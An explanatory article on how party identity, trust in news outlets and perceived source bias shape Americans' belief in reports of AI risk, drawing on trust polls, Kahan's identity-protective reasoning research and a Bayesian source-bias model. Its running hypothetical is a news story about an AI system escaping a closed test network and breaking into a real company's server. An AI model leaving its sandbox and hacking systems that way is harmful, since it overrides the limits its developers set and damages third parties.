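# Party, identity and trust in news about AI risk

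## What surveys of trust in news measure and what they predict

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, from hacking and job losses to the loss of human control or human extinction. Few people can observe these harms themselves, so they learn about them from journalists, officials, companies and scientists, and whether they believe these sources may depend on whom they trust. In the United States, where most of the research on this subject comes from, supporters of the two main parties differ widely in how much they trust the press. People may therefore accept or dismiss news about AI risk according to their politics and who is reporting it.

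Suppose The New York Times reports that an AI system, given a hacking exercise by its developers inside a closed test network, got onto the open internet and broke into a real company's server. A Democrat who trusts the paper and a Republican who does not both read the article. In YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), a poll of 2,102 adult citizens in May, net trust in the Times (the share who call its news trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy) was 73 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The Republican might decide that the paper invented or exaggerated the incident, or might believe the whole report and still see no reason for the government to act.

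The newspaper's name at the top of the page is a source cue, meaning information about who is speaking or publishing. Source discounting is believing a claim less because of who makes it, with the content held the same. The Republican is discounting the source if they believe the report less than they would believe the identical text under the name of a trusted outlet. The content must be held the same because the two readers could disagree about the article for reasons unrelated to the Times, such as what each already thinks of technology companies. In that case, removing the paper's name would change nothing.

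### What a story about AI risk asks people to believe

An article like this one usually mixes several kinds of statement. The statement that the system left its test environment and broke into a server is a technical claim, meaning a claim about what an AI system did or can do that could be checked against evidence, in this case server logs. The article may also quote someone warning that systems of this kind will escape human control within ten years, which is a forecast and can't be checked yet. It may also quote a senator who wants developers to obtain a license before releasing a powerful model, which is a policy demand.

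Distrust of the newspaper matters differently for each of these. To accept the technical claim, a reader must believe the paper reported one past event honestly and competently, and the developer or a rival outlet can confirm it. Accepting the forecast depends more on trusting the judgment of whoever makes it, often an AI scientist, and people may trust AI scientists more or less than they trust the press. Support for the policy demand depends mostly on the reader's own values. A Republican who opposes new federal regulation can reject the license and still accept that the break-in happened. When polls ask how concerned people are about AI, the answers reflect all of these judgments, so a difference between the parties would not show what they disagree about.

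### How pollsters measure trust

Surveys measure trust in news as a person's stated expectation that news organizations report accurately and fairly. Pollsters ask about the media in general, particular outlets, or a single story.

The polling company Gallup runs the longest American series on trust in news in general. It asks how much trust and confidence people have in the mass media (newspapers, television and radio) to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". According to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025), between 68% and 72% of Americans gave one of those answers in the 1970s. By 1997 the figure was 53%. It fell to 44% in 2004 and has not reached a majority since. In September 2025 it was 28%, the first reading below 30%. Among Republicans it was 8%, among independents 27% and among Democrats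 51%.

A year later, trust in the media had recovered somewhat. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, Gallup's own account of the September 2026 poll, attributed the rise mainly to a sharp increase among Republicans. Trust stood at 33% among all adults, 22% among Republicans, 31% among independents and 50% among Democrats, according to Fischer (2026), *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, written for the news site Axios. These polls are fairly small. The 2025 poll sampled 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025), and the margin for Republicans alone must be wider. The Republican increase from 8% to 22% is still more than sampling error would normally produce.

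Comparing such figures across pollsters requires some care because pollsters differ in whom they count as a Republican. Party identification is the party a person claims as their own. Many Americans call themselves independents but say they lean towards one party when asked. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, usually counts these "leaners" with that party, while Gallup reports independents as a separate group. Pew's Republicans therefore include people whom Gallup would leave out and who are probably less attached to the party.

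Pew's question is also easier to answer favorably. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), 62% of adults had "a lot" of or "some" trust in the information they get from national news organizations, almost twice Gallup's figure for the same month. For local news organizations, the share was 75%. A third series comes from the Weidenbaum Center, a research institute at Washington University in St. Louis, which surveyed 2,954 Americans in October 2025. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports that 37% trusted political information from traditional media "most of the time" or "just about always". The share was more than half among Democrats and roughly one in four among Republicans.

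| Poll | What it asks about | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2025 | Mass media | 28% | 8% | 51% | 43 |
| Gallup, September 2026, as reported by Fischer | Mass media | 33% | 22% | 50% | 28 |
| Pew Research Center, September 2026 | National news organizations | 62% | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Pew Research Center, September 2026 | Local news organizations | 75% | 69% | 81% | 12 |
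| Shin, October 2025 | Traditional media, for political information | 37% | about 25% | over 50% | about 25 or more |

The party gap in the last column is the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on the same survey question. Democrats are more trusting in every version of the question, but the share of Republicans who trusted the press in September 2026 ranged from a fifth to a half, depending on the wording. Trust looks even lower when the question is open-ended. Mediaite's *New CNN Poll* (2026) describes a survey in which CNN and the polling firm SSRS asked 2,480 Americans whether there was a specific person or source they trusted to tell them about politics. Of those asked, 55% said there was not, while only 5% named Fox News and 2% named CNN.

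American trust in news is low by international standards. The Reuters Institute, a research center at Oxford, runs an annual survey for its Digital News Report. Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) puts overall trust in news at 25%, compared with an average of 37% across 48 markets. The American figure fell 5 points in a year and is the lowest since the institute began tracking trust in 2015. This low trust is one reason to be careful about applying American findings to other countries.

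More specific surveys ask about named outlets. Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources*, gave 9,482 adults a list of 30 sources. Respondents marked the sources they had heard of, then which of those they trusted, and then which of the rest they distrusted. CNN and Fox News showed nearly opposite partisan patterns. Among Democrats (including leaners), 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while among Republicans 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Among Republicans, 56% trusted Fox News, while 64% of Democrats distrusted it.

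How well known an outlet is also affects these numbers. Only 14% of Republicans said they trusted the Tucker Carlson Network, fewer than said they trusted CNN, but only 6% distrusted it, because many had never heard of it or had no opinion. Analysts therefore often use net trust, the share who trust an outlet minus the share who distrust it. The Associated Press (2025) reported that net trust was positive for 23 of the 30 sources among Democrats and eight among Republicans, with only Forbes and The Wall Street Journal on both lists. YouGov found a similar pattern a year later with a longer list of 48 outlets, where net trust was positive for 42 among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Ten outlets had positive net trust in both parties, including The Weather Channel and several that cover business and finance.

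The parties look further apart when surveys report net trust than when they report the share who trust an outlet. In the Pew survey, 58% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans trust CNN, a gap of 37 points. Net trust in CNN, calculated from the same answers, is +44 among Democrats and −37 among Republicans, a gap of 81 points. By YouGov's rule of thumb, differences in net trust are about twice as large as differences in the share who trust an outlet. The 73-point party gap in net trust in The New York Times therefore probably corresponds to a gap in the high thirties in the share who trust it, which is still large.

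General trust polls are little help in predicting whether people will believe a particular story. To find that out, a researcher has to show people an article or a headline and ask whether they believe it. It is better to randomly assign people to see the same text under different outlets' names. The difference in belief between the groups then directly measures source discounting, which a general question about the mass media can't measure.

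### The simple prediction

Suppose general trust in the press did govern belief. Some elementary algebra shows what would follow. Let *t* be the share of a party's supporters who trust the press, *a* the chance that a trusting person believes a given story, and *b* the chance that a distrusting person believes it. The share of the party that believes the story is then

*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b* = *b* + *t*(*a* − *b*).

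If *a* and *b* are the same in both parties, subtracting the Republican share from the Democratic one gives

party gap in belief = (party gap in trust) × (*a* − *b*).

In the strong version, people believe everything from a press they trust and nothing from a press they distrust, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. The gap in belief then equals the gap in trust. On Gallup's 2026 figures, 22% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats would believe a Times report that an AI system broke out of its test environment. On the 2025 figures, 8% and 51% would. Most Republicans would dismiss news of AI risk in the national press. If concern about AI comes from believing such stories, Democrats would be much more concerned than Republicans.

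Several other things would follow too, and they make the prediction easier to test:

- Independents would stand closer to Republicans than to Democrats, since 31% of them trust the media.
- Republican belief in AI risk stories would have risen sharply between the autumns of 2025 and 2026, along with Republican trust.
- Age would matter greatly among Democrats and little among Republicans. In Gallup's combined data for 2023 to 2025, trust ran from 38% among Democrats under 30 to 69% among those 65 and older, a wider spread than the 2026 gap between the parties. Among Republicans it ranged only from 6% to 17%.
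- The party gap would shrink by about half if local outlets carried the story, because Pew Research Center finds a 12-point gap in trust for local news and a 23-point gap for national news.

The results are much less extreme if a trusting reader believes the story with probability *a* = 0.8 and a distrusting reader with probability *b* = 0.4. On the 2026 Gallup figures, about 49% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats would then believe it, a gap of 11 points. The gap depends on *a* − *b*, how much less likely a distrusting reader is to believe the story, and none of the trust surveys measures this. The common inference from "8% of Republicans trust the media" to "Republicans will not believe this" assumes that distrust removes nearly all belief in a story.

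The formula also has no term for what the story is about. It treats a technical claim, a forecast and a policy demand alike if the same newspaper prints them, which is probably wrong for the reasons already given.

### Reasons to doubt it

One problem is that "the media" means different outlets to different people. Liedke and Shearer (2025), in *Many Americans who generally distrust national news organizations still express trust*, compared people's answers to Pew's general question with their answers about the 30 named sources. Among those who trusted national news organizations, about half or more trusted each of ABC, NBC, CBS, CNN and PBS, and people seem to have mainly these broadcasters in mind when they answer the general question. Those who distrusted national news organizations were much less likely to trust these five, but more likely to trust the six listed sources with the most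 conservative audiences, including Breitbart, Joe Rogan's podcast and Fox News.

For Fox News, this seems to reflect the party makeup of each group. In March 2025, 53% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats told Pew that they had at least some trust in national news, so most of those who distrusted it were Republicans, who tend to trust Fox News. But among Republicans alone, those who trusted the national press were more likely to trust Fox News (61%) than those who distrusted the national press (51%). Republicans who distrusted the national press were still more likely than other Republicans to trust the podcasts and smaller conservative outlets.

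About half (51%) of the Republicans who say they distrust national news organizations nonetheless trust Fox News, one of the biggest. If Fox News carried the report of the AI system's escape, many of these people would hear it from a source they trust, and their answer to the general question would poorly predict how they judged it. Liedke and Shearer found that Democrats who distrust national news organizations did not trust any particular source much more than the others, though 32% of them trusted ABC News, compared with 11% of the distrusting Republicans.

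Local news also scores higher on trust than news in general. In the Reuters Institute survey that put Americans' trust in news overall at 25%, local television scored 56% and regional or local newspapers 53%, according to NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (2026). Part of the difference comes from how the Reuters Institute scores individual brands. People rate each brand from 0 to 10, a rating of 6 or more counts as trust, and people who have never heard of the brand are excluded. Still, a question about news in general misses much of people's trust in local outlets, and local papers often reprint national stories.

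People also use outlets that they say they do not trust. Shin found that 73% of Republicans had got political information from traditional media in the previous week, about three times the share who trusted it. Independents trusted it about as little as Republicans did, but only 59% of them had used it. It seems likely that these Republicans believe some of the coverage, perhaps the plain facts more readily than the commentary, because it is hard to see why so many would keep returning to a source from which they believed nothing. That would put *b* well above zero, although use does not prove belief, and some of them may have been constantly irritated by it.

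People also get news from sources other than the national press. In the YouGov poll, 60% of Americans had got news from social media in the past month and 45% had heard news from a friend, relative or acquaintance. The story of the escaped AI system may no longer mention the Times when it reaches our Republican reader. Somebody who hears it from a brother-in-law who works in computer security has a different source cue for judging it.

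Some people may also answer questions about the media insincerely, to show which side they are on, which political scientists call expressive responding. Poll trends give this some support. In Gallup's series, Democrats' trust rose from 51% in 2016 to a peak of 76% in 2018, when Donald Trump was president and at odds with much of the press, and was back to 50% by 2026. The accuracy of American newspapers probably did not improve and then deteriorate that much. In Pew's series, Republicans' trust in national news rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, after Trump had returned to office.

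Pew has seen a similar pattern when it asks whether criticism from news organizations keeps political leaders from doing things they should not do. Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) explains that, since the early 2000s, supporters of each party have tended to agree more when the other party holds the presidency. People seem to value criticism of the president more when they did not vote for him.

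The pattern does not always hold. Republicans were more likely to endorse the watchdog role in August 2026, under a Republican president, than in September 2024, under a Democratic one (73% against 67%). Party loyalty alone does not easily explain why trust in national news fell in both parties between March and September 2025, by 12 points among Democrats and 9 among Republicans. People also respond to events at particular outlets. CBS's new owners made Bari Weiss, an opinion journalist and critic of the left, editor-in-chief of its news division, and Democrats' net trust in CBS then fell by 32 points in one year of YouGov's polling. Those Democrats may have watched the news and thought it worse, or they may only have heard who was in charge. We cannot tell which from a trust score, and the same is true of Republicans' trust in the Times.

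If distrust is partly a show of loyalty, its effect on belief could go either way. A Republican who tells a pollster he has no trust at all in the media, mostly to express dislike of it, may still believe a report that an AI system broke into a server, because nothing in the report offends his side. In that case, the simple prediction overstates the party gap. But loyalty might also affect how he responds to the story itself. If worry about AI came to seem like something only Democrats feel, he would have a reason to reject the report wherever he read it, including on Fox News.

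## The view that people reject news that threatens their group

People may also reject a report because believing it would put them at odds with their own group, such as their friends and family. This is called identity-protective reasoning. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, has made the best-known case that Americans reason this way about climate change, guns and nuclear power. If he is right, which newspaper published a story may matter less than which side people associate with it.

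Kahan points out in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate or on policy, so getting the facts wrong puts neither her nor anyone she cares about in more danger. But the people around her notice her opinion, and where it has become a sign of whose side she is on, the wrong one could do her serious harm. Kahan argues that it is therefore rational for her to treat evidence in a way that keeps her in agreement with her peers.

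A short inequality captures the comparison. Let *p* be the chance that her opinion changes what society does, *L* what she would lose if society gets it wrong, and *s* the social cost of holding a view that her group rejects. She does better by siding with her group whenever

*s* > *pL*.

If *p* is one in ten million and she would pay a million dollars to avoid the harm, *pL* is ten cents. Almost any awkwardness at a family dinner is worse than losing ten cents. She need not do this calculation consciously, and Kahan does not think she is lying about what she believes. But he thinks the result is disastrous for everyone, because a society whose members all reason this way can't agree on evidence about the dangers it faces.

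The argument fits some kinds of AI risk better than others. One person's opinion about human extinction has almost no effect on whether it happens, but someone who makes a mistake about whether to give an AI agent access to her bank account, or which trade to train for, will suffer the consequences herself. Identity-protective reasoning should therefore be weaker for hacking and job losses than for loss of human control, at least when people are making decisions about their own lives.

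### Kahan's experiments

Kahan and his colleagues usually sort people by their values rather than by party. One scale runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, and another from individualist to communitarian. They expect hierarchical individualists to dismiss environmental and technological risks, because accepting them would justify restraining markets and would challenge the people in charge, and egalitarian communitarians to accept such risks, because they already resent industry as a source of inequality and selfishness. These types overlap only loosely with Republicans and Democrats.

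Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested whether people judge who counts as an expert by what that person concludes. They showed 1,500 American adults a fictional scientist who had a doctorate and a professorship from leading universities and was a member of the National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw the same credentials, but the researchers randomly assigned each participant an excerpt from his book saying either that climate change was an established danger or that the evidence was unsettled.

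When the scientist called the danger of climate change established, people with individualist and hierarchical values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian and communitarian values to call him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the second group was more than 50 points less likely to do so. A poll finding that most people trust scientists is therefore weak evidence that they will trust a particular scientist who warns about AI. But the experiment doesn't prove that group loyalty caused these differences, because someone already confident in their view of climate change might reasonably doubt the competence of a scientist who seemed to have got it wrong.

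Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a closer comparison for AI than climate change, which Americans had already been arguing about for years. Nanotechnology was new and wasn't associated with either party. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2008) surveyed about 1,850 Americans in December 2006, over 80% of whom had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 of them read only a short neutral description. The other 350 also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as faster computers and new treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater on a four-point scale.

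| Group | Description only | With benefits and risks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Republicans | 2.66 | 2.74 | +0.08 |
| Democrats | 2.66 | 2.62 | −0.04 |

Higher scores mean a more favorable view of nanotechnology. The average score barely changed, but the two groups with opposed values moved apart after reading the same text, even though no politician had told them what to think. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2008), the version published in *Nature Nanotechnology*, became a standard reference for the claim that information alone can divide people over a new technology.

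The effect was small. Each group moved by about a sixth of a point, and if the 350 informed participants divided evenly, each combination of values had only about 90 people. The parties started level and ended 0.12 points apart, a difference that Braman and colleagues did not report as statistically significant. The text also gave arguments for both sides, so one group may have found the benefits more persuasive and the other the risks, without either rejecting anything. Nanotechnology has not become a party issue since. The experiment suggests that values can push people in different directions, but that this alone is probably not enough to make a technology a party issue.

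Kahan found that Americans who understood science better were more divided by party over global warming. In a 2014 survey of about 2,000 Americans, he measured scientific knowledge and reasoning with 18 questions and asked whether human activity was the main cause of global warming. At an average score, a liberal Democrat was close to 80% likely to say yes and a conservative Republican less than 20%. At one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90% and 13%. If ignorance caused the disagreement, the better-informed should have agreed more. Kahan (2013) drew a similar conclusion in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, from an experiment in which the most reflective participants showed the most ideological bias.

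The wording of a question can also change what it measures. Religious Americans were much less likely than others to agree that humans developed from earlier species, but the difference disappeared when the question began with "according to the theory of evolution". They evidently knew what the theory says but would not endorse it as their own belief. Asking people whether AI could escape human control might likewise measure allegiance, while asking what most AI scientists think about this could measure knowledge.

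### How a technical question gets a side

Most risks never become tied to group identity. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, note that Kahan found no party difference in views about radiation from cell phones or living near high-voltage power lines. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, attributes the exceptions to "toxic social meanings" that tie a factual position to a group's identity, which makes changing one's mind about the fact look like joining the other side.

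Party leaders can create that tie by publicly taking a position that supporters may adopt, which is called a leader cue. Few people have time to study whether AI developers should need licenses, and a trusted politician's position gives them a quick guide to what people like themselves think.

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) separated loyalty to a leader from agreement with his politics by studying Donald Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on a range of policies. In early 2017, they asked Americans about these policies, telling some that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one, and not mentioning him to the rest. Republicans tended to move towards whichever position they were told was his, even when it was the liberal one. This is hard to explain if people follow leaders only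 because they already share the leaders' principles.

Those were policy demands, and a person might defer to a leader on policy but not on matters of fact. In November 2015, Swire and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements that Trump had made during his campaign, either under his name or with no source. When his name was attached, Republicans who supported him believed both the true and the false statements more, and Democrats believed both less.

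The researchers then explained which statements were true and which were false. Trump's supporters believed the false ones less after reading the corrections, but did not change how they planned to vote. They could accept that he had been wrong about a fact and still support him. Identity should stop people from accepting a fact only if their group treats that fact as a test of loyalty.

How an issue first reaches a legislature affects which side leaders take. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four "partisan triggers" in early American AI policy: how people define the problem, what policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing area of policy the issue falls into. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four episodes in which states passed laws on the use of AI.

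| Trigger | Less party division | More party division |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Idaho, 2019: secrecy of software that scores defendants before trial | Colorado, 2021: racial discrimination in insurance pricing |
| Policy tool | Illinois, 2019: employers must notify job applicants and get their consent before AI reviews their video interviews | Illinois, 2021: some employers using AI must report applicants' race |
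| Who takes part | Colorado, 2022: six academics back limits on facial recognition | Colorado, 2021: insurers face civil rights and consumer groups, with no academics |
| Existing policy area | Colorado, 2022: facial recognition in schools as well as policing | Survey: use of AI by police alone |

The Idaho case shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. Supporters of the bill first argued that the software might be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then focused on the public's inability to see inside the "black box". Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the right of public inspection, and passed the bill unanimously. The bill also had help from the American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers and took part in the drafting because the software threatened its members' business.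 This meant that an established industry was asking for a new rule on business, which some Republicans might otherwise have resisted.

The legislators also agreed on a good deal in the survey. Jacobson and colleagues found that 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than fairly easy to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

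Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey took part, including roughly 43 Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed moderate differences between the parties. The four episodes all ended in new laws, so they leave out bills that party conflict killed. They also concern bias, privacy and secrecy rather than loss of human control. Still, they make it plausible that AI looked bipartisan partly because nobody had yet settled what kind of issue it was. Jacobson and colleagues think this unsettled period has been coming to an end as lobbying becomes better organized and specific rules replace vague concern.

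### What the view predicts for AI risk

If group loyalty governs belief in AI risk, the parties should differ little while their leaders are silent or agree. They should start to separate when their leaders take opposing positions, even if trust in the press stays the same. That opposition may have begun when Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September 2026. If belief instead depended simply on trust in the press, a party gap should exist from the start.

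The division should then be largest among people who follow politics closely. The standard explanation, from John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), is that attentive people are more likely to hear what their own leaders say and to recognize which arguments come from the other side. Kahan, who measured skill with science and numbers rather than attention to politics, has a different explanation. He thinks skilled people are better at finding reasons to keep believing what their group believes.

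Barber and Pope's results complicate this prediction. Strong Republicans followed Trump's cue more readily, but so did people who knew little about politics. This may still be consistent with Zaller, because the experiment gave everybody the cue. Outside an experiment, an inattentive Republican may never hear what Trump thinks about AI, even if he would be willing to follow him. If so, attentive people would divide first, and others would divide later if the issue became prominent enough to reach them.

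The view also allows for backlash, a shift away from a claim after hearing it. A Republican who was mildly worried about AI might hear a Democratic senator warn about extinction and become less worried. If he became only a little more worried while a Democrat became much more worried, the party gap would grow without any backlash. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a comparison group that didn't hear the warning.

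Technical claims should be the hardest to turn into signs of party identity. A report that an AI system broke into a server does not obviously insult either party. It could threaten Republicans if they thought accepting it meant accepting new federal regulation, or Democrats if a Republican president used it to justify expanding domestic surveillance. The same report could therefore start to divide people a year after they had accepted it without argument.

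*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey study finding that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow existing political divides in North America. Politicians may already be able to use these divides.

### Are skilled reasoners more biased?

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) note in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* that studies with large, representative samples have failed to reproduce Kahan's claim about skilled reasoners. Their own analysis combined 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgments about whether news headlines were true.

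Sultan and colleagues examined separately how well people tell true headlines from false ones and how readily they call headlines true in general. A simple accuracy score combines the two. People were readier to call a headline true when it suited their party, an effect of 0.29 on the scale of the statistical model. This tendency was somewhat stronger among people who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking, by 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.24. The researchers advise caution about this last result because it is so modest, and they do not know why the large replications failed to find it.

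Analytical thinking had a much larger effect, 0.66, on people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. More analytical people were therefore slightly more partisan in their judgments but considerably more accurate, which differs from what Kahan's climate survey suggests. Familiarity could also explain part of the partisan effect, since people see more headlines that suit their side and tend to believe what they have seen before.

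The gap in the climate survey is real, but it could arise without skilled people twisting the evidence. They may read and remember more of what their preferred sources report. If so, how much attention people pay to the news is a safer basis than their skill for predicting their views on AI risk. There is also less reason to fear that explaining the technical evidence carefully would make educated partisans more stubborn.

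### Paying people to be accurate

Another objection is that the disagreement may be expressive responding, in which partisans give answers that flatter their side even though they know those answers are wrong. Researchers have tested this by paying participants for correct answers. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) reports that these payments consistently reduced party differences in earlier studies, though by widely varying amounts. Those studies mostly used claims that had already circulated in the news, so many participants could have known the right answer.

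To test claims that people had never seen, Stein and colleagues summarized 20 politically charged findings from academic journals in short messages and rewrote half of the messages to contradict the evidence. In three experiments, 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judged which messages were true. In the first experiment, paying participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each mistake reduced partisan bias by about a third.

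The second experiment raised the amount that paid participants could gain or lose to $1.50. Unpaid participants called true messages true 63% of the time when the messages suited their side and 33% when they did not. For paid participants, the figures were 64% and 39%. Across true and false messages, the payments reduced bias by only 22%, and the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 in bonuses. A third experiment let people avoid any risk of losing money by not rating a message true, and substantial bias remained.

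Most of this disagreement was apparently sincere. That matters for AI risk because reports about what a new system has done often make claims that are new to people. A Republican who says he does not believe such a report probably means it.

People may sincerely hold partisan beliefs for reasons other than protecting their identity. Kahan's argument requires *s*, the social penalty for disagreeing with one's group, to outweigh the penalty for a mistake. In these experiments, mistakes cost participants money, and their friends were not watching. People weighing the two penalties should have become much less partisan. Perhaps loyalty shapes beliefs through habit, long before anyone offers money. But liberals and conservatives also start with different beliefs about how the world works, and they could honestly use those beliefs to guess whether an unfamiliar claim is true.

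### Making identity matter more

A more direct test is to change how much people are thinking about their group and see whether their beliefs change. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) did this with 12,960 Americans in *Us vs Them*. According to *'Us versus Them'*, a summary from the business school Frankfurt School, they changed only the order of the questions, so that some participants thought about a threatening social group before giving their opinions and others did so afterwards. Thinking about the group first increased disagreement by 8% to 35%, depending on the topic, and also shifted answers to factual questions, though nobody received new information.

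These are relative increases, so a 20-point gap would grow to about 22 to 27 points. The effect was largest where groups already disagreed most. This suggests that reminding people of party conflict would have little effect on views about AI while the parties still broadly agree, and a larger effect once they disagree.

The evidence on AI is so far less clear. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) presented competing political narratives about AI's economic effects to 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also made people less willing to sign petitions and reduced support for the most extreme ones, which lowered polarization. This counts against the idea that giving AI a political meaning is enough to set people against each other. However,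 the experiment dealt with jobs and the economy, and willingness to sign a petition is a different measure from belief in a report.

Wang (2026), an economist at Villanova University, registered a trial on identity and AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*. Wang planned to recruit 600 to 800 people and first ask what consequences they expect from AI. One random group would then reflect on its economic identity, another on its cultural identity, and a third on neither. Everyone would divide $100 among four organizations that address different effects of AI, and answer questions about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination.

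The trial was due to end on November 1, 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. With 600 participants, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations in how opposing identity groups respond. That is a large effect for a short writing or reflection task, and the trial could easily miss a smaller one. Participants state their expectations about AI before they think about their identity, so the trial can test whether identity changes what they want done about AI, but not whether it changes what they believe AI will do.

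## The view that people discount sources they judge biased

A Republican who doubts the Times's report of the escaped AI system may think the paper would have run an alarming story about AI whether or not the system got out, rather than be protecting his place in a group. In that case, the story gives him little reason to change his mind. A car buyer discounts a dealer's praise for a car on his own lot for the same reason, since dealers praise bad cars as well as good ones.

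On this view, discounting a source is ordinary inference. A statement is good evidence if the source would have been much less likely to make it were it false, and weak evidence if the source would have made it either way. So someone who cares only about the truth should believe the same statement less when it comes from a source they think is biased.

### The Bias-and-Expertise model

Psychologists already had mathematical models of how a rational listener would treat what other people say. Some gave each source a single score for reliability, and others separated a source's expertise from its honesty. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, argue that these models leave out bias, which matters most in politics. Suppose a politician has repeatedly defended her party's failed policies. Listeners who track only her reliability will expect her to be wrong again, so if the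 party's next policy succeeds, they will expect her to condemn it, whereas anyone who follows politics would expect her to praise it.

In Young and de-Wit's model, a listener hears a source assert or deny a claim. The listener already has some opinion about how likely the claim is, and about three features of the source:

- how likely it is to be biased, so that its politics rather than the facts determine what it says
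- which side it would favor if it were biased
- its expertise, meaning how likely it is to know the truth if it is impartial

Claims can also favor a side. For example, a report that an AI system broke into a server may help people who want AI regulation. A biased source asserts any claim that favors its side and denies any that favors the other. An impartial expert tells the truth, while an impartial non-expert guesses and is right half the time. The listener then uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update both his belief in the claim and his opinion of the source.

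Perceived bias is the extent to which a listener thinks a source would make a claim whether or not it is true. A journalist who interviews only AI pessimists and sincerely reports what they tell her is biased in this sense, even though she isn't dishonest. Perceived expertise is how likely the listener thinks an impartial source is to know the truth.

The effect on belief in the claim comes down to three numbers. Let *b* be the chance that the source is biased (unrelated to the *b* in the earlier formula about trust), *d* the chance that its bias favors the claim, and *e* its expertise. Then

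P(says true | true) = *bd* + (1 − *b*)(1 + *e*)/2

P(says true | false) = *bd* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *e*)/2.

The term *bd* is the same in both lines because a source biased towards the claim asserts it regardless of the facts. The rest of each line comes from impartial sources, each of which is right with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)/2 = (1 + *e*)/2. The likelihood ratio is the first line divided by the second, and the listener's new odds are the original odds multiplied by this ratio.

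Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that an AI system recently broke into a company's server. The Times then reports that one did. If the reader sets *e* at 0.8 and thinks the paper has little bias towards such stories (*b* = 0.2, *d* = 1), the probability of this report is 0.92 if the break-in happened and 0.28 if it didn't. The ratio of the two is about 3.3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 0.82, or a probability of 45%. The table compares this reader with three others who also start from 20%. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for news about AI.

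| How the reader sees the source | *b* | *d* | Chance it reports the break-in if true | Chance it reports the break-in if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little bias, towards the claim | 0.2 | 1 | 92% | 28% | 45% |
| Much bias, towards the claim | 0.8 | 1 | 98% | 82% | 23% |
| Much bias, direction unknown | 0.8 | 0.5 | 58% | 42% | 26% |
| Much bias, against the claim | 0.8 | 0 | 18% | 2% | 69% |

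### Statements against interest

The source in the last row of the table is as heavily biased as the one in the second, but the reader ends at 69% instead of 23%. A source biased against the claim would have denied it, so when the source asserts it, the reader can conclude that bias did not determine what it said this time. When *d* is 0, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 + *e*)/(1 − *e*), which does not depend on *b*, so the source is as convincing as an impartial one with the same expertise. It is also more convincing than a source the reader thinks is probably fair (*b* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5), which would leave the reader at only 53%.

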